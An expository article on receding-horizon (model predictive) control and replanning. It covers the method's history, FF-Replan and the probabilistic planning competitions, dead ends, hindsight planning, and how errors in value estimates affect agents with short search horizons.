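# Receding-horizon replanning and opportunism: whether agents that look only a few steps ahead can reach strong positions

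## Plans, policies and short search horizons

Receding-horizon control is a method of making a sequence of decisions without settling on a complete plan. The agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, works out the best course over a fixed number of steps, takes the first step, and then plans again from its new position. Engineers call the method model predictive control and use it to run refineries and robots. Production planners call it rolling-horizon planning, and chess programs choose their moves in much the same way.

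One claim about power is that an agent must discover a long, elaborate plan before it can gain much of it. A receding-horizon agent never has such a plan, so how much power it gains is evidence for or against the claim.

### States, rewards and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. The *state* consists of the facts about the world at a given moment that affect what happens next, such as the position and speed of a car, or the positions of the pieces on a chessboard and whose turn it is. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and a *model* is a rule for predicting the state that follows. A *reward* is a number that scores an action taken in a state. Control engineers usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which changes only the sign. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy,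 2025) separates the true state of the world from the observations an agent receives, but also describes the simpler case in which the agent sees the full state, which is enough to explain the method.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Rewards that arrive late usually count for less, and the *discount factor*, written γ, fixes how much less. It is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more, so the total is

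r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but less than 0.003 per cent when γ is 0.9. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with γ near zero as short-sighted. Discounting is also mathematically convenient because it keeps the total reward finite when a task never ends, but *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) warns that this does not prove it suits a given problem. One alternative is to judge the agent by its average reward per step.

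A *plan*, in the strict sense, is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whatever the agent observes along the way. Engineers call this open-loop control. A *policy* is a rule that chooses each action from the agent's current state, which is called closed-loop control. Plans are much easier to find. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a planner needs only one action per time step, while a policy needs one for every state that might arise, and that a machine following a fixed plan can do without sensors. However, such a machine cannot react to anything. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that computing the best policy quickly becomes intractable, even for systems of moderate size.

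The last term is the *value function*. For a given policy, the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. The value under the best possible policy, V, satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γV(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and if the outcome is random, the agent averages over the possibilities. The equation implies that an agent that knew V exactly could compare the states one step away, pick the best action, and do as well as an agent that had worked out the entire future. Real agents seldom know V, so they use a *value estimate*, an approximate score for everything expected to follow from a position. The estimate may come from a hand-written formula, training or simulation.

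### The receding-horizon procedure

Call the number of steps the agent searches H. The procedure is then:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Using the model, search the sequences of H actions available from that state, and predict where each one leads.
3. Score each sequence by the rewards along the way plus the value estimate of the position at its end.
4. Take the first action of the best-scoring sequence.
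5. Discard the rest of the sequence.
6. Return to the first step, starting from the state that has actually come about.

For a three-step search, the score in the third line is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³E(s₃), where E(s₃) is the estimated value of the end position. Practical programs usually prune, sample or use numerical optimisation instead of examining every sequence, but the loop is the same.

Gammelli and colleagues justify the fifth line, which discards the rest of the plan, on the grounds that it lets the agent use fresh measurements in its next decision. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argues that by comparing what its action did with what the simulation predicted, the agent can correct for a faulty model, noise and other surprises. Some agents carry out several steps before they search again. For example, *How long is long enough?* (2024), on the scheduling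 of energy storage, describes a planner that looks 36 periods ahead and commits to the first 24.

The procedure fits both categories defined above. Each search produces a plan, which the agent replaces before completing it. The loop as a whole is a policy because the action it selects depends on the agent's current state.

### Where the method came from

*Teaching MPC* (2021) traces receding-horizon replanning back at least to work by Propoi in 1963 and by Lee and Markus in 1967. Bertsekas (2024) writes in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that it was part of the folklore of optimal control and operations research (the mathematical study of planning and logistics) in the 1960s and 1970s.

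In operations research, the problem arises because a factory runs indefinitely but its planners can forecast only a limited time ahead. Sethi and Sorger, in *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*, describe the usual business practice, which is to forecast a certain number of periods, decide what to produce in the first, and repeat the process one period later. They argue that businesses do this because forecasts of the distant future are expensive, unreliable, or both. They also report a 1977 simulation study by Baker, which suggested that schedules made this way are quite efficient, with some exceptions.

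Chemical engineers gave the method its name and its first big industrial successes. In a doctoral proposal of August 1969, Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, proposed a version called dynamic matrix control, an algorithm that would calculate future moves of the valves and other controls and use feedback to correct prediction errors. According to Skogestad and Adams (2025), in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, Cutler got the chance to test it in 1973, when a strike closed Shell's New Orleans refinery to its ordinary workforce. He managed the catalytic cracking unit there and spent three or four months locked inside, with the authority to try the idea on a working plant. Shell adopted the method, and its engineers presented it publicly in 1979. In France, Jacques Richalet had developed a similar software package by 1973, and Skogestad (2025), in *Original work on DMC by Charlie Cutler*,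 thinks it unlikely that either man knew of the other's work before 1979. Given the earlier work of Propoi and of Lee and Markus, it is safer to call Cutler's proposal the start of one industrial line, although Skogestad dates the main idea of model predictive control to it.

Refineries suited the method because their processes change slowly enough for the computers of the time to finish each search. They also have hard limits on variables such as temperature, which an engineer can write directly into the search.

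The same structure developed separately in game programs. Bertsekas finds the architecture of model predictive control in both AlphaZero, the 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, and TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s. Both search a limited number of moves ahead, then use a trained evaluator to score the positions at the end. One difference is that a chess program must account for an opponent who chooses the replies, while a refinery controller faces only disturbances.

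### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

The word "horizon" causes trouble, because different authors attach it to different things. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning* it is the number of stages over which someone evaluates the agent's performance. For Gammelli and colleagues it is the number of steps the controller searches. Three separate lengths are at issue:

- the *search horizon*, which is how many steps ahead the agent explicitly searches;
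- the *range of concern*, which is how far into the future outcomes count for the agent, whether or not it searches that far;
- the *path length*, which is how many steps the agent ends up taking.

Suppose a visitor without a map has to walk from the edge of an unfamiliar city to the central station. Three roads lead onward from every junction, each with a sign giving the distance to the station by that road. At each junction, the visitor reads the three signs and takes the road with the shortest distance. The visitor sees the station after forty junctions.

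The search horizon here is one junction, but the path has forty junctions and the range of concern extends at least to the train, several hours away. The signposts make up for the short search because each number is a value estimate that summarizes the entire remaining walk. Reading three signs at each of forty junctions requires looking at 120 numbers, whereas there are about 12 billion billion possible sequences of forty choices among three roads.

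Each length can change independently of the others. A visitor with a street map could plan the whole route before setting out, which would extend the search horizon to forty without changing the range of concern. Another visitor might care only about the next five minutes and take the shadiest street at every corner. That visitor could still miss the train, even after studying the whole map. If the station were around the corner, the path would be short for any visitor. An agent often cannot know the path length when it sets out.

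If an agent gives every end position the same score, nothing beyond the last searched step can affect its choice, even if its discount factor is close to 1. To take later consequences into account, it needs an estimate of each end position's value. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds a learned estimate of long-term value to the rewards of the first few steps. In a simulated control task, the planner earned substantially more reward when it searched five steps ahead than when it searched one, and it set off the system's safety override less often. Searching nine steps gave no lasting advantage over five. These results come from a single task.

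Older evidence of the same kind comes from production planning. *An Analytic Framework for Evaluating Rolling Schedules* (1979) showed, for a model with quadratic costs, that performance improves steadily as the planner looks further ahead, and that setting conditions on the end of the planning period can improve it dramatically. According to Sethi and Sorger, a simulation study by McClain and Thomas concluded that good end conditions might be worth more than extra periods of information.

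A short search sometimes loses nothing. Operations researchers call a planning period a *forecast horizon* if the best decisions for the present remain best in the infinite-horizon problem, whatever the data beyond that period turn out to be. A storage operator whose planning period meets this test has no reason to look further, and *How long is long enough?* uses "long enough" in this sense. Sethi and Sorger add that if a planner could find such a horizon in every period at no cost, rolling forward would produce an optimal schedule for the infinite-horizon problem.

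An agent's search may not be long enough. Gammelli and colleagues give the case of an autonomous car that approaches an obstacle at high speed with too short a horizon. By the time the search reaches the obstacle, the car can no longer stop before hitting it. In their treatment, an engineer can keep the car in states from which it can still stop by choosing the end-of-search score and the set of states in which a search may end, without necessarily lengthening the search.

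### What counts as a strong position

A position is strong for a goal if an agent starting from it has a good chance of achieving that goal. This chance depends on how the agent plays, so the definition must specify a policy. A chess endgame that is a certain win for a master may be a probable draw for a beginner, because a state's value can be far higher under the best policy than under the agent's actual policy. For an agent with a short search, the value under its actual policy matters most. A position that only a forty-move plan could exploit is of little use to a player who sees four moves ahead and cannot tell which moves make progress.

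A position can be strong for one goal or for many. Suppose a traveller might want to reach any one of ten towns tonight. A seat on the last express to one of them gives a 95 per cent chance of reaching that town and no chance of reaching the other nine. A place in the main concourse at noon, with money in hand, gives a 70 per cent chance of reaching any of the ten. The seat is better for a traveller who wants the express's destination, but averaged over all ten towns with equal weight, the seat scores 9.5 per cent and the concourse 70. *Power* means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from a given position, and several formal measures try to capture it. An agent with only one goal may gain power without wanting it for its own sake, if the route to that goal passes through a position like the concourse.

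When the visitor to the unfamiliar city examined three roads at the first junction, the station was not on any of the stretches in view. It entered the search only at the end. Similarly, a position enters the search of any receding-horizon agent with an accurate model once it lies within H steps. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses one index for how many steps ahead a predicted state lies and another for when the prediction was made. If an agent that searches four steps ahead reaches some state at step 40, the predictions it made before step 36 may not have included that state, and no single search covered the whole route. Can an agent therefore reach a strong position that none of its searches contained until the last few steps?

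## What replanning adds to a fixed plan

A receding-horizon agent plans again after each step. The effect of replanning is easiest to see in a task short enough for every search to reach the end.

### Two moves and four plans

In an example from Murphy, an agent chooses up or down twice, then receives a payoff. If it starts with down, it gets 20 whatever it does next. If it starts with up, it enters state A or state B with equal probability. In state A, choosing up again yields 30 and choosing down yields nothing. In state B, these payoffs are reversed.

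The four possible plans have these expected payoffs:

- up, then up: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15
- up, then down: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15
- down, then up: 20
- down, then down: 20

An agent with a fixed plan can therefore expect at most 20. An agent that goes up, sees whether it is in A or B, and then picks the matching move gets 30 every time. The extra 10 comes entirely from the observation between the moves.

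The observation is valuable only because the agent cannot predict it and the right second move depends on it. If up always led to A, the plan "up, then up" would earn 30 without observing anything. More generally, the best fixed plan does as well as the best policy in a problem without chance, a fact that *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a set of lecture notes, relies on. An agent gains nothing by replanning if it has a perfect model of a predictable world and its search reaches the end of its task.

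### Three ways to replan

A replanner can look before its second move and still miss 30, because the result also depends on the first move, which the agent has to choose before there is anything to see.

Under *open-loop feedback control*, the agent finds the fixed plan with the highest average payoff across all possible outcomes, takes the first action, and repeats the calculation from wherever it lands. Murphy defines model predictive control this way. In the example, the agent compares the four averages and goes down because 20 is the highest. It then looks, replans, and finds that both remaining moves have a payoff of 20. It does no better than the fixed plan because it judged the upper branch without considering that it could look before moving again.

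*Certainty-equivalent control* replaces each chance event with a single typical outcome, such as the average or the most likely one, and plans as if that outcome were certain. Suppose the agent assumes that up leads to A. It expects 30 from "up, then up", so it goes up, but half the time it lands in B. There it replans, chooses down, and still gets 30. If it had stuck to its original plan, it would have earned only 15 on average.

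A third agent searches only one move ahead, but it has the correct value of each state it could reach: 30 for A, 30 for B and 20 for the state below. It goes up and gets 30, although it searches only half as far ahead as the others.

Now suppose that both moves from B give a reward of 0. B is now a *dead end*, a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. Going up yields 30 or 0, an average of 15, even for an agent that looks. The open-loop feedback agent still goes down and gets 20. The agent with correct values also goes down, because 15 is less than 20. The certainty-equivalent agent still assumes A and goes up, but half the time it reaches B and has to replan when every plan yields 0.

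| Agent | Average payoff, original version | Average payoff, B a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed plan | 20 | 20 |
| Open-loop feedback | 20 | 20 |
| Certainty-equivalent, assuming A | 30 | 15 |
| One-move search with correct values | 30 | 20 |

The certainty-equivalent agent makes the same calculation in both versions and expects 30. In one version it does as well as any agent could, but in the other it does worse than an agent that never looks. If it had assumed B instead of A, it would have gone down in the dead-end version and collected 20.

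### When replanning cannot hurt

The table suggests that open-loop feedback is the cautious choice, and a theorem confirms it. As *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* states it, open-loop feedback control never has a higher expected cost than the best fixed plan, so its expected total reward is never lower.

The proof works backwards from the end of the task. Let Fₖ(s) be the expected total from the best fixed plan when the agent is in state s with k moves left, and let Rₖ(s) be the replanner's expected total from the same state. With no moves left, the two are equal. Suppose the replanner does at least as well as the best fixed plan from every state with k moves left, and consider a state s with k + 1 moves left.

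1. The replanner finds the best fixed plan from s, which is worth Fₖ₊₁(s), and takes its first action. It receives a reward r and arrives in some state s′.
2. From s′ it could simply carry out the rest of the old plan. The rest is itself a fixed plan, so the best fixed plan from s′ is worth at least as much.
3. By assumption, the replanner does at least as well from s′ as the best fixed plan from there.

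Averaging over the states that might follow gives

Rₖ₊₁(s) = E[r + Rₖ(s′)] ≥ E[r + Fₖ(s′)] ≥ Fₖ₊₁(s)

where E stands for the average over chance. The same step then covers k + 2 moves, k + 3 and so on, up to the full length of the task.

The agent can always keep its old plan, so it changes course only when a new plan looks at least as good, and it is assumed to judge plans correctly. This assumption is demanding because the agent must know the true probabilities, find the best plan exactly, and search to the end of the task. An agent with a short, receding horizon has no guarantee that replanning will do at least as well as the old plan, and it may postpone its goal indefinitely. The lecture notes cite an example by Bertsekas in which a longer search horizon makes a controller perform worse.

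Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that replanning does at least as well as a fixed plan. The notes' author does not find this very exciting, because a fixed plan is often a very bad way to control anything subject to disturbances. In the two-move example, the replanner barely meets that standard.

Certainty-equivalent control has no such guarantee and, according to the notes, can do strictly worse than the best fixed plan. The proof fails in the dead-end version because the agent ranks its plans by a false account of what might happen. Its first plan may therefore be worse than the best fixed plan, and by the time it replans, it may be too late to recover.

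### Why assuming a single future often works

Despite this risk, most practical controllers treat their predictions as certain. One reason is the amount of computation an exact policy requires. In the notes' example, a small communication network or production line with ten queues, each holding up to 20 jobs, has roughly 10 trillion states. Open-loop feedback control doesn't have to cover every state, but it must still average each candidate plan over the possible disturbances. A certainty-equivalent controller only has to find a good plan for a single predicted future.

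The simplification causes no loss when the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the disturbances are independent of one another. The certainty-equivalent policy is then exactly optimal, a classical result of control theory. Most real systems are nonlinear, and for them the loss depends on the size of the disturbances. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) proves that for smooth, unconstrained problems the loss grows with the fourth power of the noise level σ, which is roughly the standard deviation of the disturbances. When the noise is small, halving it cuts the loss to about a sixteenth.

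The loss is of order σ⁴ for two reasons. First, the disturbances average out to zero, so their first-order effects cancel and the remaining effects are proportional to σ². The best action for the noise-free problem therefore differs from the truly best action by an amount of order σ². Second, a smooth payoff curve is flat at its maximum, so missing the peak by a small distance d lowers the payoff by only about d². Substituting σ² for d gives σ⁴. If σ is 0.1, the action is off by roughly 0.01, and the loss is of order 0.0001.

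*On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) reports the same order of error for an agent that repeatedly solves a noise-free problem from its current state. In both results, the agent always plans to the end of the task, so its horizon shrinks as the end approaches. The results therefore cover only the error from ignoring noise, not the error from planning that stops before the task ends.

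These results help to explain the method's record in refineries, where a controller makes many small corrections to a process that rarely strays far. They do not cover the two-move example, because the agent must choose either up or down, with nothing in between, and a coin toss between A and B is not a small disturbance. Messerer and colleagues also use a numerical example to show that the fourth-power relation may break down when there are states the system must avoid. For example, a driver who expects no wind may find that the fastest line round a mountain bend runs along the edge of the road. Replanning after each gust keeps the car close to that line, where a small gust in the wrong direction is enough to send it over the edge.

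### FF-Replan and the planning competitions

Artificial intelligence researchers tested the same simplification on problems that involved a lot of chance, and at first it did far better than they expected. The first International Probabilistic Planning Competition took place in 2004. Each competing program received a description of a problem, including the possible outcomes of every action and their probabilities, then sent actions one at a time to a server that simulated the results. It had 15 minutes to make up to thirty attempts at each problem. Most programs used the probabilities explicitly in their planning, but the winner, FF-Replan, discarded them.

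*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that, before acting, rewrites the problem so that each action has only one possible result. The program gives the rewritten problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, and follows the plan FF returns. If an action has an unexpected result, the program calls FF again from the new state. It continues until it reaches the goal or runs out of time.

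The rewriting step has two versions. The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, as if the agent could choose which outcome occurs. If a die throw has six possible results, the planner has six actions to choose from, one of which is "throw a six".

The winning version reached the goal in all thirty attempts on 13 of the 20 problems. Yoon and colleagues later ran the choose-your-luck version on the same problems, and it reached the goal every time on 16. Twelve of the winning version's 13 perfect scores came from variants of two tasks, stacking blocks and delivering boxes. Actions in these tasks sometimes fail, but a failure does little harm. If the program drops a block on the table or a lorry arrives in the wrong city, the program plans again from there.

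The other problems show more clearly what replanning can and cannot do. The scores below are numbers of successes in thirty attempts.

| Problem | Dead ends? | Most likely outcome only | Choose-your-luck version | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a destination, roadside help available | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Drive to a destination, no roadside help | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Air travel in which each step rarely succeeds | No | 0 | 30 | 30 |
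| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Stack blocks that may explode | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The two driving problems are close to a controlled experiment. In both, the car may get a flat tyre, and only one of two routes has spare tyres along it. If the driver can telephone for a spare, a flat tyre only delays the car, and both versions of FF-Replan always arrive. If the driver can't, a flat tyre where there is no spare ends the journey. FF-Replan plans as though the tyres will hold, so it does not favour the route with spares, and it arrives less than a quarter of the time, while another planner in the competition arrived every time.

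In the air travel problem, each step of a journey is very unlikely to succeed on any attempt. The version that keeps only the most likely outcome therefore treats every step as certain to fail and can't find a plan. The other version wrongly assumes that each step will succeed, so it replans and tries again after every failure until it completes the journey.

Yoon and colleagues ran FF-Replan on the 135 problems from the second competition, held in 2006, although it was not an official entrant. The choose-your-luck version beat every official entrant in five of the nine problem types and came second in the other four. Its success rate, averaged over the nine types, was about 77 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the official winner.

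FF-Replan sometimes took many more actions than its competitors. In a game of catching balls, its successful attempts took 588 actions on average. The official winner took about 20 but succeeded less than half as often. In the 2006 version of block stacking, one rival solved every problem with half as many actions as FF-Replan.

Part of FF-Replan's advantage was speed. The competing planners had a harder problem to solve, and on large instances many of them found no solution in the time allowed. On these problems and with this much computing time, making a quick plan that could be corrected later often worked better than careful reasoning that the program could not finish. The competitions therefore do not show that ignoring probabilities leads to better decisions than using them correctly.

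### Problems with no second chance

Yoon and colleagues were wary of the result. They called their program a strawman, hoped that other researchers would soon beat it, and thought most of the competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. Many of the driving problems in 2006 did not require a careful choice of route, and on some that did, FF-Replan seems to have been lucky with its tyres. The exploding-block problems were also easier than in 2004. Yoon and colleagues suggested that organisers could run a replanner on draft problems to check that it did badly.

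Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to define the problems on which a replanner ought to do badly, which they called "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post that summarises their work, gives three conditions in informal terms:

- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
- Where the paths divide, the agent's choice affects which one it is likely to take.
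- There is a dead end that the agent can make more or less likely by its choice of action, at a point where each of the actions in question still has some chance of leading to the goal.

Without the last condition, an agent loses little by ignoring the probabilities. It can recover from any mistake if there are no dead ends, and careful planning doesn't help if no choice affects the risk of reaching one. Ordinary block stacking fails the test because the worst accident is a dropped block. The two-move example passes if B is a dead end and any payoff above zero counts as reaching the goal.

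In one of Little and Thiebaux's examples, a climber is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls out, someone will certainly put the ladder back. The climber can also try to get down alone, but with a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action assumes that the climb down will succeed, and chooses it because it is the shorter plan. A planner that assumes it can pick the outcome of each action, and minimises the number of steps, makes the same choice. Both fail in 40 per cent of cases, and replanning can't help after a fatal fall.

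A third way of rewriting the problem gives the right answer for this example. It keeps every outcome as a separate action and assigns an outcome of probability p a cost of −log p, so less likely outcomes have higher costs. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to go exactly as written. Calling for help has a cost of 0 and the solo climb has a cost of about 0.51 in natural logarithms, so the climber calls for help.

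This method fails on other problems because it does not account for what happens when a plan goes wrong. Suppose an agent can try one door as often as it likes, and each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of opening it. A second door opens 60 per cent of the time, but a failed attempt locks the agent in for good. The method selects the second door because a plan to use it is more likely to work the first time, even though an agent that keeps trying the first door is almost certain to get through.

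On a long path, even a small risk of a dead end at each step adds up. If each attempt at a step succeeds one time in twenty and failure does no harm, the agent needs twenty attempts per step on average and arrives late. If each step needs only one attempt but carries a 2 per cent risk of a dead end, the agent has only a 36 per cent chance of completing fifty steps. Cutting the risk to 0.2 per cent per step raises that chance to 90 per cent. An agent that replans can therefore travel a long way without foresight if its mistakes are reversible, but otherwise it has to recognise a dangerous step before taking it.

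### Planning in hindsight

FF-Replan's main fault is that it plans for one convenient future. Yoon and colleagues proposed planning for many futures instead, drawn at random according to the true probabilities. They adapted the idea from *hindsight optimisation*, which Wu, Chong and Givan described in 2002. The program first draws random numbers that determine the outcome of every chance event. The problem then contains no chance, so a fast planner such as FF can solve it. The program records the first action of the solution, draws another future, and repeats. After many repetitions, it takes the action it recorded most often.

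This counts dead ends roughly in proportion to their probability, but a simple vote can still go wrong. In 60 per cent of the climber's futures, the solo climb succeeds and is the quicker way down, so it wins the vote if the planner prefers short plans. It is safer to test each first action in every sampled future and compare the average results. Calling for help succeeds in all of them and climbing in only 60 per cent, so the climber waits for the ladder. In the dead-end version of the two-move example, the vote is a tie, but the averages are 15 for up and 20 for down.

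Averaging leaves a subtler error in place, because the planner chooses its moves in each sampled future with every chance outcome already known, and a real agent has to choose without knowing them. Suppose the agent in the two-move example had to commit to its second move before chance decided between A and B. In every sampled future, the planner would pick the matching move and score the upper branch at 30. A real agent would have to guess and would average 15, so if it followed the planner it would give up a certain 20 for a branch worth less.

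Open-loop feedback values a position as though the agent will learn nothing more, and hindsight values it as though the agent has already learned everything. The true value under the best policy is at least the first estimate and at most the second. For example, when B is a dead end and the agent can look between its moves, the best fixed plan and the best policy are both worth 20. The best plan in hindsight averages 25, because the planner would go up in the lucky half of futures and down in the rest.

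Planning in hindsight is also slow, because the program must solve many problems before each action. Later planners save time by ignoring actions that are unlikely to help and by reusing old plans that still apply. Schmalz's *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* describes a newer family of replanners that find a rough solution quickly and improve it for as long as time allows. These replanners cannot guarantee that the solution is the best or that it will lead to the goal. Schmalz proposes a planner, CoGNeRe, that uses techniques from operations research to provide such guarantees.

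Yoon and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, *policy rollout*. For each available action, the program simulates taking it and then following FF-Replan until it reaches the goal or a time limit. It repeats each simulation several times and takes the action with the best average result. On the 2006 exploding blocks problems, a prototype did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

In the two-move example, rollout makes the certainty-equivalent agent score as well as the agent with correct values, although its replanner still assumes that up leads to A. In the original version, simulating up and then replanning gives an average of 30, against 20 for down, so the agent goes up and scores 30. When B is a dead end, the same simulation gives 15, so the agent goes down and scores 20.

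A version of the earlier proof applies here. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* shows that if the agent knows exactly what its old policy would earn from each next state, choosing the best next state at every step does at least as well as the old policy. The agent needs only one step of explicit search, since the simulations cover everything after it. In a long game, simulating play to the end before every move may take too much computation, which is one reason programs learn to estimate the value of a position instead.

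## The value estimate at the end of a short search

A program that searches only one step explicitly is still looking far ahead if it simulates play to the end before every move. A stored value estimate can replace those simulations and is almost instant, but it will usually be wrong for some positions. How well an agent does with a short search depends on how large those errors are and which positions they affect.

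### Why one step is enough with exact values

An agent that knows the true value function V needs to search only one step, and the Bellman equation shows why. If the agent always takes an action that attains the maximum in that equation, then V(s₀) = r₀ + γV(s₁), where r₀ is the reward it receives and s₁ is the state it reaches. The same equation holds at s₁, s₂ and so on, and substituting each into the one before gives, after n steps,

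V(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the agent's rewards add up to V(s₀), which is by definition the most any policy can collect.

As Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields, the best policy for a task with a fixed end generally changes as time runs out. If the score at the end is the true value function, the best policy stays the same, so it doesn't depend on where the search ends.

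Consider a long row of numbered squares. An agent starts on square 0, and at each step it moves one square left, moves one square right or stays where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for entering square 10, which ends the task, and nothing for anything else. The discount factor is 0.9. From square s the agent needs 10 − s moves, and the reward comes with the last of them, so the true value is

V(s) = 0.9^(9−s)

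The value is 1 at square 9, 0.387 at square 0 and 0.314 at square −2. An agent on square 0 that searches one step with these values scores a move to the right at 0.9 × 0.430 = 0.387, staying at 0.349 and a move to the left at 0.314. It moves right, and keeps moving right until it reaches the goal.

*Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* notes that it is enough to get the differences between values right for the states the agent can reach by the end of its search. Adding 5 to the score of every square, including square 10, would raise all the options equally, so it wouldn't change any decision.

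Doubling every score, by contrast, changes the differences between scores. The agent would still walk to square 9. There, entering square 10 is worth 1, while staying put appears to be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that looks one step ahead would wait beside the goal forever. It would have to search seven steps ahead before entering looked better than waiting.

### A single wrong score

Now suppose every score is exact except that of square −2, which is 0.6 instead of 0.314. If several sequences tie, the agent picks the one that reaches the highest-scoring square soonest and then stays there.

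| Search horizon | Best score going right | Best score ending on square −2 | First move from square 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.387 | out of reach | right |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.486 | left |
| 3 | 0.387 | 0.437 | left |
| 4 | 0.387 | 0.394 | left |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.354 | right |

The score for going right is the same in every row because a longer search ends on a better square but discounts its value more, and with exact values the two effects cancel. The score for square −2 is 0.6 multiplied by 0.9 once for each step of the search, so it falls as the search gets longer. With a horizon of two, three or four steps, the agent walks to square −2 and stays there, collecting nothing. With five steps, 0.9⁵ × 0.6 = 0.354 is less than 0.387, and the agent goes right.

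A five-step search is enough only because the agent starts on square 0. On square −1, the same agent compares 0.354 with 0.349 and goes left. An agent that starts on square −2 has to search seven steps ahead to leave.

The first two rows also show that a longer search can do worse. The one-step agent never sees the faulty square and reaches the goal, while the two-step agent sees the square and settles on it. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, calls such examples artificial and recommends the longest search that computing time allows, because a longer search nearly always helps at least a little. That advice is sound if errors are small and evenly spread. But a longer search also compares more positions, and the agent picks the highest-scoring one, so a single large overestimate within reach can decide the outcome.

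### How much error a search can absorb

Suppose no score is wrong by more than ε. At the end of an H-step search, discounting reduces that error to γᴴε. In the worst case the agent overrates one action by this amount and underrates another by the same amount, so a single choice costs it at most 2γᴴε. Adding up the discounted cost of all its future choices gives a total loss of at most

2γᴴε / (1 − γ)

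The bound shrinks as H grows, but it is very loose. The error on square −2 is 0.286, and the bound guarantees that the agent will collect anything from square 0 only if it searches at least 26 steps ahead. Five steps are actually enough, and the goal is only ten squares away.

Bertsekas uses Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, to explain why short searches often do much better than such bounds suggest. The method starts from a guess, replaces the curve in the equation with its tangent line at that guess, and solves the equation for that line instead. The solution becomes the next guess. If the first guess is good enough, the error shrinks very quickly.

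The Bellman equation is solved for the value function. For any fixed policy, the equation is a straight line, and Bellman's curve follows the best line at each point. An agent that chooses the best action according to its estimate is in effect picking the line that touches the curve at that estimate. Solving that line's equation gives the policy's actual performance. One step of search therefore produces a policy whose performance is exactly the result of one Newton step from the estimate toward the best possible performance.

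Bertsekas illustrates this with a simple control problem. When all the problem's constants are 1, a machine at distance x from its target makes a correction u, which moves it to x + u, and each step costs x² + u². The lowest possible total cost is 1.618x², and the machine achieves it by removing 61.8 per cent of the remaining distance at each step. An agent that looks one step ahead and scores the end position at K times the squared distance removes K/(1 + K) of the remaining distance at each step. Its actual total cost is x² multiplied by (2K² + 2K + 1)/(K² + 2K).

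| K in the estimate (correct: 1.618) | Share of distance removed per step | Actual cost, as a multiple of x² | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | infinite | infinite |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.000 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.667 | 3% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 1.620 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 1.625 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 75% | 1.667 | 3% |

In the last row, an estimate 85 per cent too high raises the cost by only 3 per cent. Close to the correct value, halving the error cuts the excess cost to about a quarter. Bertsekas calls this relation superlinear because the excess cost shrinks proportionally faster than the error.

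The top row is the exception because its agent scores every end position at zero. It finds no benefit in moving, so it never moves and its cost grows without limit. If it looks two steps ahead, it does as well as a one-step agent with K = 1, and with three steps its cost is within 0.1 per cent of the best. In Bertsekas's account, each extra step of search improves the starting point for the Newton step and widens the range of estimates from which the method works.

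The machine can make corrections of any size, so a small error makes its correction slightly wrong. The agent on the row of squares has only three moves, so a small error causes no mistake. With a two-step search from square 0, the agent still goes right when the score of square −2 is as high as 0.478, about 50% above its true value. At 0.479 it goes left and loses everything. The average accuracy of an estimate is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent will do when a few large choices decide the outcome.

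### Estimates that do not overstate

One condition rules out the failure at square −2, whatever the size of the errors. It requires that, for every state,

E(s) ≤ maxₐ { r(s, a) + γE(s′) }

where E is the estimate. In words, the score of a position must not exceed what the agent can find by searching one step further. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* proves a version of this result for costs. If the condition holds everywhere, an agent that searches one step collects at least as much from each state as its estimate there. The proof applies the inequality at one state after another, as in the argument for exact values.

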